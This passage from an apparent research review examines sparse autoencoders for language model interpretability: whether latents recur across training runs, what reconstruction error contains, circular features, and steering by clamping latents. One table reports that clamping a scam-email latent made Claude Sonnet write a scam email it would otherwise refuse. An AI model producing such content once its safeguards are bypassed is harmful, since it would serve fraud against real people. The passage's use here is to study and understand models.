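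The tests have even more trouble separating similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary three times each. Of 34 scores, only seven differed between variants by clearly more than chance would explain, and four of those measured reconstruction. Description scores were not among the seven. On some of the other scores, a different variant came out best in each of the three training runs. If a small design change improves the description score in a single run, the improvement may be due to chance.

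Two of the six tests failed more seriously. The first trains a classifier on data in which two properties always occur together, such as a profession and a gender, and checks whether removing latents for the second property corrects the classifier. The second checks whether removing the latents for one profession leaves the classifiers for other professions intact. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained for longer. On artificial data, the first test also ranked a dictionary of true features below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. Because of these failures, earlier SAEBench comparisons that relied on the two tests are weaker evidence.

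Chanin couldn't check description scores against known features because the artificial activations have no text to describe. There is therefore better evidence that the scores are repeatable than that they are valid.

### What a high description score establishes

A high score is good evidence that a short phrase separates the text on which a latent fires from random text. Latents have this advantage over neurons, and it makes descriptions useful for finding latents worth a closer look. But a high score doesn't establish that the phrase is narrow enough, that the latent depends on anything the language model learned, or that the latent's direction is right.

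The output check from 2023 addressed the last of these problems, because the tokens that a latent promotes depend on its decoder direction. Shuffling the directions would have sharply lowered the 74% figure. Later tests mostly dropped this check, and latents in the middle of a deep model have no fixed list of promoted tokens to check. The closest substitute is intervention scoring, one of the five methods of Paulo and colleagues. It measures whether a description accounts for what changes when researchers intervene on a latent, and it can explain some latents that the other tests miss.

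The expectation that language models could describe latents in place of people has held up well, and costs have fallen enough to do this for whole dictionaries. Language models have taken over less of the work of checking those descriptions. The common scores leave out three things that a trustworthy check needs: excerpts that nearly fit the description, a comparison with a model with random weights, and a test of what the latent does.

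## Whether separate dictionaries find the same latents

If dictionaries from two separately trained language models both contain a latent for Arabic script, the match suggests that the models share a feature. If both dictionaries were trained on the same model from different random starting weights, the match shows only that dictionary training is repeatable. Neither result establishes that the model uses the latent's direction. Researchers can check that only on artificial data, where they choose the true directions.

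### Latents in separately trained models

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 4,096 latents from their two one-layer transformers, which differed only in random seed. They paired each latent in the first dictionary with the latent in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the neurons of the two transformers. For the Arabic-script latent, it was 0.91.

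The latents' effects on the output seemed much less similar. Across the whole vocabulary, the logit effects of the two Arabic latents had a correlation of only 0.23. Two other latents, which fire on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*, had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between their logit effects. Both strongly promote the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and their effects differ only on tokens where those effects are small. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation by the latent's effect on the token that actually came next. By this measure, latents that fired on the same text also tended to help predict the same tokens.

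"Towards Monosemanticity" concluded that features have "some existence beyond individual models". It called its comparison the most minimal version of universality, because the two transformers had the same architecture and training data. As further evidence, it cited earlier work that found similar units, such as neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and capital letters, in one-layer models with a different activation function.

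Each transformer had its own dictionary, so the figure of 0.72 reflects differences between the dictionaries as well as between the transformers. A latent without a close match may stand for a feature that the second transformer lacks, or the second dictionary may have split the same features differently. Training another dictionary on the first transformer would help separate these explanations.

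Later studies compared models of different designs. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) found that latents from different models span similar spaces, particularly in the middle layers and for groups such as calendar words, although some parts did not match. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) reports that similarity persists between models that differ fourfold in size. These results are evidence of shared structure between models, but two dictionaries can span similar spaces while having few individual latents in common.

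### Two runs on the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on the same MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights.

The Hungarian algorithm matched each latent in one dictionary with its own partner in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. It was run once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this rule, the dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

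Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on the detection test. The most similar latent in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, responds to fragments of words. A single training run can therefore miss latents that people would find meaningful.

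Earlier studies found over 90% agreement between dictionaries for GPT-2, but those dictionaries were narrower and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with L1 than with TopK. Agreement rose with longer training and fell as they increased the width or the number of active latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,384 latents to measure the effect of the sparsity rule. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a latent whose decoder cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do.

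| Sparsity rule | Active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The newer sparsity rules give better reconstruction, but their latents are less likely to recur in separately trained dictionaries. The one-layer study used an L1 penalty and a narrow dictionary, which both favour agreement, so it would probably have found less agreement with a wide TopK dictionary.

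### How the matching rule changes the number

Requiring each latent to have its own partner makes little difference to the share that match. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share when they let several latents match the same nearest neighbour, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same for GPT-2. The required similarity matters much more. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but it allows an angle of about 45° between two directions, so projecting one onto the other preserves only about half (0.7²) of its squared length.

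Ghosh and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with 500-million-token versions, and their results show that a threshold can have a large effect. In the table, the looser rule requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings give a latent the same partner, while the stricter rule also requires both cosines to reach 0.7.

| Dictionary | Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner and cosines of at least 0.7 |
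|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The looser figures may partly reflect shared starting weights. In two of the paper's three example matches, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. This would hardly ever happen by chance among thousands of latents, so the runs probably began from the same random weights. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, which may also have inflated apparent matches between layers. Shi and colleagues found that the reported stability of archetypal dictionaries came from identical starting weights, and that the design had no advantage when the starting weights differed.

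Studies also differ in which latents they count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) leaves out latents whose own encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less. It also ignores the sign of the cosine when matching latents, so two latents that point in opposite directions can count as a match.

None of these rules tests whether matched latents do the same thing. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent from a vision model's activations, separately removed the matching latent learned in another training run, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary width. No pairs passed when Li shuffled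 the partners or used dictionaries with random decoder directions.

The same comparison at the layer where the latents are removed shows why a cosine of 0.7 isn't enough. The relative error there is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how well the two latents' activations agree across the input, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the activations are identical, so that $r$ and $\rho$ are both 1, a cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6. To bring the error down to 0.25, the cosine must be at least 0.875. Li found that this cheaper calculation almost always predicted the result at the output. The experiments used only image models, so the pass rates may be different for language models.

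### Unstable latents and the subspaces they span

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations to find out which latents recur. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones and responded more to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

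Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction also reduced variance explained and worsened the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents because they activate less often.

However, unstable latents do not point in arbitrary directions. A classifier trained to recognise them by direction in one dictionary worked about as well on a dictionary from another run. The main directions they span in one run also approximate those in other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore suggest that each run divides up the same region of activation space differently. The unstable latents effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Two random subspaces of 450 to 500 dimensions would overlap considerably, so the classifier is better evidence of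 a shared region than the overlap alone.

An artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions shows how this could happen. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. New training runs almost always found the 80 again, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A few latents are enough to reconstruct any vector in a plane, so finding the original 20 directions does little to reduce the loss. The researchers acknowledge that some unstable latents in GPT-2 may have other causes.

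More training reduces this instability but doesn't seem to remove it. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues give a theoretical reason. They prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents if, among other conditions, all the best solutions contain the same directions. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data can't determine which one training will find. This helps explain why dictionaries can do well at preserving a model's predictions long before separate training runs find the same latents.

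Repeatability still reveals what description scores can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high description scores.

### Recovering planted directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether dictionaries find the right directions, using synthetic data built from 3,200 features with random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was active on 0.625% of examples, independently of the others, so an average of 20 were active per example. To match the data, the dictionaries had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

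BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 planted directions. Only 3 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a latent in the BatchTopK dictionary, and Shi and colleagues report the same count for JumpReLU.

A rough calculation shows how reconstruction can succeed with the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of the squared length. Repeating this 20 times would leave about 0.88²⁰, or 8%. An encoder that chooses all its latents in one step can't pick each direction based on what the earlier ones left, but 67% is well below the roughly 92% that such a search could reach even with random directions.

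TopK, however, recovered 99.9% of the planted directions, so the data contained enough information to find them even though the other designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per example leaves less room for alternative solutions. In a second test, where some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs only 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

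Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's success an artefact of the simple setup, because TopK dictionaries with frozen random parts score nearly as well as trained ones on real activations. But those scores are a poor test of whether a dictionary has found the correct directions. The GPT-2 results support their conclusion better. If TopK recovered nearly all of a fixed set of features, separate runs should agree almost perfectly, but they agree no better than BatchTopK runs. Runs could also disagree if GPT-2 had many more features than the dictionary had latents, because each run could then find a different correct subset.

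The planted features are also independent, and Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that features in real networks are correlated. Shi and colleagues note that the data also lack hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026) includes both correlation and hierarchy, with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark with 100 latents active. TopK's average best-match cosine was 0.83, compared with 0.38 to 0.50 for the other three. TopK's advantage therefore doesn't depend on independent features, though its recovery was no longer close to perfect.

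Recovery rates are hard to compare across studies because the studies define recovery differently. Korznikov and colleagues count a planted direction as found if any latent is close enough to it. *SynthSAEBench* pairs latents and features one to one, and also measures how many distinct features are the best match for some latent. A dictionary with several copies of one latent would score worse on that last measure.

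### What one latent can support

The 2023 expectation that separate dictionaries would find the same latents holds for part of a dictionary. In GPT-2, about half of the TopK latents recur in nearly every run, and these stable latents account for most of the reconstruction. Separate runs do not return the same complete list, however, and agreement may be lower still in dictionaries as wide as those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. There is reasonable evidence that different language models share structure, but less evidence that this structure divides into the same individual features in each model.

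A latent that appears in every run may still be wrong. Absorption, for example, results from the way the loss rewards sparsity, so changing the random seed won't necessarily remove it. Bricken and colleagues noted in 2023 that recurring latents might be artifacts of dictionary learning. Conversely, a latent found in only one run may point in a true direction within a crowded subspace that other runs divided differently.

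Researchers can still make claims about a named latent from one dictionary. Tests of Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent in six languages and on images show what it responds to, whether or not another dictionary contains it. They don't show that Sonnet has a single separate unit for the bridge, or that the latent's boundaries are ones Sonnet uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a full list of the model's features.

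For applications that depend on particular latents, researchers can train several dictionaries and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from recurring latents, and after brief further training these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. For a monitor based on a "deception" latent, researchers would also need to check that the matching latents fire on the same outputs, since latents with similar directions may fire on different ones.

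## What the dictionaries leave unexplained

A dictionary never reconstructs a model's activations exactly, even when most of its latents are meaningful. The same dictionary can seem nearly complete or poor, depending on what researchers measure and what they compare it with.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

Variance explained takes no account of what the model uses the activations for. Loss recovered does, by measuring the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations, and compare the damage with that of setting the activations to zero:

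$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rec}} - L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L}$$

Here $L$ is the model's ordinary loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with zeros. In the one-layer study, the main dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79%, so using the reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as removing the MLP would have. Bricken and colleagues urged caution about this figure, partly because they expected each further gain in loss recovered to require more latents than the last.

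| Dictionary | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, 4,096 latents | Loss recovered, compared with zeroing the MLP | 79% |
| One-layer model, 131,072 latents | Loss recovered, compared with zeroing the MLP | 94.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, all three widths | Variance explained | At least 65% |
| GPT-4, 16 million latents | Loss recovered, compared with zeroing the residual stream | 98.2% |
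| GPT-4, 16 million latents | Training compute that gives the same loss | 10% of GPT-4's |

The last two rows describe the same dictionary. Gao and colleagues put the 98.2% in a footnote because they thought the baseline was too easy to beat. A one-layer model with its MLP zeroed can still use its attention layer and the current token. Zeroing the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 removes everything the earlier layers computed, including which token the model is reading. The loss then rises so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the increase.

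The choice of baseline can change the loss-recovered score. Suppose a model's ordinary loss is 2.00 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.17. Zeroing the residual stream might raise the loss to 11.5, about the same as guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens. Against that baseline, loss recovered is 1 − 0.17/9.5, or 98.2%. With a milder baseline intervention that gives a loss of 2.85, the same reconstruction would score 1 − 0.17/0.85, or 80%.

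Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstruction. It would take 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. This measure is much stricter, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. The result means that the dictionary misses much of what distinguishes GPT-4 from a considerably weaker model, but not that it misses 90% of what GPT-4 does.

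The Sonnet figure isn't comparable with any of these, since the same amount of missing variance can do more or less harm depending on where it is. Within one family of dictionaries, though, the two kinds of measure move together. When Gao and colleagues changed only the width, the added loss followed a smooth power law in the reconstruction error. This relationship did not always hold when they changed the number of active latents after training.

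### What the error consists of

Some of the missing variance must come from features that have no latent yet, such as the London boroughs missing from Sonnet's dictionary. Wider dictionaries should reduce this part. But the scaling formula for GPT-4 has a term that doesn't shrink with width, so the error probably has another source too.

Some of what a dictionary leaves unexplained may be unstructured noise, which Gao and colleagues suggested as an extreme case. A dictionary can hardly compress noise. If a noise vector has 4,000 dimensions, the best of 16 million random directions explains less than 1% of its squared length, and doubling the number of directions adds only about 0.03 percentage points. The encoder could also select the wrong latents or give them the wrong strengths, even though the decoder has the right directions. Some features may also not be single directions.

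In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate these explanations by measuring how much of the error is predictable. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted linear maps from the activation vector to the dictionary's error on 150,000 of these vectors and tested the maps on the rest.

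Outside the first and last few layers, a linear map typically explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. This is to be expected if the error consists of missing features. Suppose a dictionary lacks two features with perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1, each either fully on or off. The squared length of the error is then the number of these features that are active, which equals $(a + b) \cdot x$ for an activation $x$ if the other features are perpendicular to both.

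Predicting the error vector itself was harder. The linear maps explained between 15% and 72% of it, typically about half. Shrinkage alone doesn't account for this predictable part, because a map that only corrected shrinkage would predict an error in the same direction as the activation vector, and the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation vector was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

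| | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| As width grows, in middle layers | Shrinks | Stays roughly constant |
| Variance that a new dictionary trained on it fails to explain | 54% | 59% |
| Description scores of the new latents | About 5 points higher | Lower |
| Effect on the model's predictions | In proportion to its size | In proportion to its size |

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, only the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary got wider, so the features that a wider dictionary would find must be in that part. Extrapolating the trend suggests that some linear error would remain even in extremely wide dictionaries. In other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat as width grew. The differences in the second and third rows are also small, so they are weak evidence that the two parts are different in kind.

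The last row gives some evidence against the noise explanation. When the researchers added the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved about as much as the size of the error would suggest. Adding back noise that the model ignores would have made no difference. However, some of the nonlinear error may consist of mistakes that the dictionary introduced, so part of the improvement may come from cancelling those mistakes.

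The encoder seems to account for little of the unexplained variance. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions of trained dictionaries but chose the active latents with gradient pursuit, a slower search that builds up the reconstruction step by step. With the same number of active latents, unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and its nonlinear part hardly changed. The test used only directions learned with an ordinary encoder, so a better encoder might still help during training.

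Wider dictionaries also had their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well. More width therefore reduces the error by roughly the same proportion on each token, instead of fixing the tokens where the smaller dictionary's error was large.

It is less clear whether errors of this kind are especially harmful. Engels and colleagues describe an experiment by Wes Gurnee in which reconstruction errors damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later work found that this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activation vectors. Models may simply be more sensitive to changes in directions they normally use.

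### Features with more than one dimension

In the toy networks, every feature was a single number with a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for features that need several numbers at once. It calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into simpler parts that either vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of a place might, or never occur together, as with one direction for each breed of dog.

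A circle passes this test. A point at angle $\theta$ has the coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. These are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. But both are nonzero at most points, and all of this remains true however the axes are rotated.

Dictionaries tend to cover a multidimensional feature with many latents that have similar directions, so the researchers grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

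To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers posed questions such as which day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model computes with it. For the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore carried nearly all the information about the day in those layers.

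The plane spanned by the dictionary's latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task. At layer 8 of Mistral, changing the day in the dictionary's plane shifted the logit difference between the old and new answers by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When the researchers applied both planes two layers earlier, the dictionary's plane still produced a shift of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. A group of latents can thus capture a circular feature well even though no single latent corresponds to it.

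Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle of days represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) later tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a constant speed, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if it were switching between seven states rather than moving continuously.

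In Llama, across 22 clock times on each day, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane in which the days of the week form a ring. Clock times moved an activation at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving an activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, whereas moving it in a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, activations for the days formed seven clusters with almost nothing between them.

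This makes the days less of an exception to the toy assumption than they first appeared. The seven days, only one of which is active at a time, could be seven one-dimensional features with overlapping directions in a plane, much like the pentagons in the toy networks. But the toy theory wouldn't explain why the days are in calendar order, or why a model can use that order in arithmetic. Colours and other properties may still vary continuously, and Gupta and colleagues recommend testing each proposed shape separately.

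### Activations as sums of sparse features

In the notation of Shi and colleagues, the toy assumption says that an activation vector is a sum of feature directions $w_i$, each multiplied by its feature's value $f_i$. For trained networks they allow a residual $\xi$, which stands for noise or structure that the sum doesn't cover:

$$x = \sum_i f_i w_i + \xi$$

This approximation has held up fairly well. A few hundred latents account for most of the variance in Sonnet's activations. In the test based on squared length, the activation vectors also behaved almost exactly as a sum of nearly perpendicular features should.

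A sparse sum of fixed directions is probably not a complete description of a model's activations. Every large dictionary leaves a substantial error. Part of that error hardly shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, and that part affects the model's predictions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues proposed replacing each direction with a small subspace and each feature value with a short vector, which can represent circular features. But they found few interpretable examples and didn't know whether more exist. When a dictionary covers a circle with many directions, the error it leaves is mostly nonlinear, so such features could account for some of the nonlinear error. How much is unknown, and dense signals or nonlinear combinations of features could also contribute.

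### Small in variance, large in effect

Unlike the toy networks, a standard sparse autoencoder doesn't weight features by importance, so a feature counts in proportion to its squared length, whatever the model does with it. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5, provides evidence that a representation's size and its effect can be very different. The title refers to a theory in neuroscience. People can describe and reason with only a small part of what their brains process, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains for general readers.

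The study chose directions by their effect on the model's output instead of their contribution to the activations. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream $h$ at one token affects the final layer at that token and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

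Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that tends to make the model produce that token now or later. In a deep model, the matrix $J_\ell$ is thus an average version of the one-layer model's fixed link to the output. The study calls the sparse combinations of these token directions the J-space.

To measure how much of a concept lies in the J-space, the researchers recorded activations for prompts of the form "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each resulting vector with 16 J-space directions, which accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance.

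They then asked Sonnet to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped the representation of its choice for that of another sport. Swapping only the J-space part brought the new sport into the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other 93% or so of the representation did this in only 5% of trials, although they had scaled both changes to the same size. Swapping the token directions themselves did it in 88%.

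Directions chosen for their effect on output tokens have a built-in advantage when the task is to name something. A second test reduces this advantage by using concepts that the model never mentions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify a spider. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, they estimated each hidden concept from other text and split it as before into a J-space part, with roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they also held the J-space part at its original value.

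A dictionary could explain 90% of the variance in a concept's representation and still miss most of what makes the concept available for reasoning. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left as much as 35% of the variance unexplained. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in any layer examined. Although the models differ, the comparison shows that a dictionary's ordinary error is large enough to hide something as important as the J-space.

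It is unclear whether dictionaries miss this part. Only a small fraction of the latents in Anthropic's dictionaries had directions aligned with the J-space, though in a large dictionary that can still be many latents. Most of the others represented syntax and similar low-level information. The next MLP amplified the best-aligned latents most strongly. In some layers it amplified them more than the token directions, which the researchers took as a sign that these latents may be closer to the representations the model uses.

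The remaining variance also affects the model's output. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Sonnet processed a Spanish passage, it named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten most active J-space directions at each token, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification. A low share of variance therefore understates a representation's importance for some tasks but not others.

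The method provides directions only for single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it can't show how the concepts in an activation relate to one another. The researchers can't make sense of some of its readings, and it finds little in the first third of the model, perhaps because it fails there. In a broader test that applied the same swap to many questions, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, and swaps of number words did especially badly. The main results come from Anthropic's closed models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) has since found that similar swaps can redirect the answers of models that process images and text, although the effect depends on which directions the researchers choose and how they intervene.

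## Whether latents drive behaviour and beat simpler methods

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good dictionary should let people monitor a network for a particular latent, and change the network's behaviour predictably by changing the latent's value. Both uses require more than a latent that fires on the right text. For steering, changing the latent must also change the output in the way its description suggests. Neither use is worthwhile unless the latent works better than a simpler tool, such as a prompt or a linear probe, or takes fewer resources.

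A latent's correlation with a concept is weak evidence of its effect on the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence, because claims about a network's computation require an intervention. Templeton and colleagues ablated every active latent on each of two prompts to Claude 3 Sonnet and found a correlation of only 0.12 between a latent's activation and how much removing it changed the answer. On the prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects.

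### Pinning and clamping

Besides removing latents from the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues held individual latents at a high value while the model generated text. The model wrote Arabic script when they held the Arabic latent high, and base64 when they held a base64 latent high.

These results are convincing but unsurprising, because a latent in a one-layer model has a nearly fixed effect on each token's logit. Suppose a latent raises the logits of Arabic tokens, relative to other tokens, by 0.5 per unit of activation. Pinning the activation at 10 raises them by 5, which multiplies the odds of an Arabic token by $e^5$, or about 148.

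In the middle of Sonnet a latent's effect isn't fixed, so the outcome is harder to foresee. Templeton and colleagues tested the addition latent on a short Python program. The program defines a function that multiplies two numbers and calls it on 1 and 2, and the prompt asks Sonnet for the output. Sonnet normally answers 2. The intervention has four steps, which the researchers applied at every token:

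1. Run the dictionary on the activation vector $x$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. Replace the addition latent's activation $f_i$ with a chosen value $\alpha$, here five times the highest activation seen in the dictionary's training data.
3. Rebuild the vector with the new value and add the error back.
4. Run the remaining layers on the result.

Sonnet answered 3 when the latent was clamped, and explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. The latent fires on code that adds any numbers, so its direction is unlikely to promote the token "3" by itself. The later layers more probably treated the function as addition and computed 1 + 2.

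Written as an equation, the new vector is

$$x' = \hat{x} + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i + e = x + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$$

Clamping a latent just adds a multiple of one direction to the activations, as older steering methods do, and the dictionary supplies that direction. The reconstruction error cancels out, so a dictionary can steer well even if it reconstructs badly.

Other latents in Sonnet had equally recognisable effects:

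| Latent | Clamped to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times its maximum | Sonnet describes itself as the bridge |
| Code error | 3 times | Sonnet invents an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 times | Sonnet gives the output that faulty code would have without the bug |
| Unsafe code | 5 times | Sonnet reserves one byte too few for a piece of text |
| Scam emails | 10 times | Sonnet writes a scam email that it would otherwise refuse to write |
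| AI assistant | −2 times | Sonnet says it is a person |

### What extreme values can establish

Almost all of these experiments push a latent far outside its normal range. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically required this, but that values around 100 times the latent's maximum made Sonnet repeat a single token. They suspect that large values are needed because related latents are usually active together, and clamping changes only one of them.

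Clamping a latent to five times its maximum may produce an effect that doesn't occur at ordinary strengths. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.2h - 1)$, where $h$ is the latent's activation, and $h$ never exceeds 4 in real text. The neuron's input is then at most −0.2, so the latent never switches it on. At five times the maximum, $h$ is 20 and the neuron outputs 3, so clamping reveals a connection the model never uses on real text. The researchers make a related point about a latent for hatred and slurs. Clamping it to 20 times its maximum made Sonnet alternate between racist abuse and self-hatred, which they compare to forcing the model to do something its training taught it to resist.

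Ablation is better evidence than clamping about normal operation because zero is within a latent's ordinary range. The addition latent has some ablation evidence, since it had one of the ten highest estimated ablation effects when Sonnet was asked to run code containing an addition function. For most of the other latents in the table, the evidence comes mainly from clamping.

Latents also differ in how easily they can be used to steer a model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first selected latents that had some effect on the output, then tested them at steering strengths of up to 20. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the selected latents at layer 20 did not respond within this range, compared with 46% at layer 36.

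A latent's description is a poor guide to how well it steers the model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent two scores, both based on the tokens its direction most promotes. The input score measures whether the latent fires on those tokens, and the output score measures whether the model produces them when the latent is amplified. Latents with high output scores steered well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour did not give the best steering. It suggests adding split latents whose directions resemble a probe's.

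### Sonnet's latents and directions from a few examples

If clamping only adds a direction, a researcher could get one without a dictionary. The simplest way is to average the activations on examples of a concept, average those on examples without it, and subtract:

$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{j \in +} x_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j \in -} x_j$$

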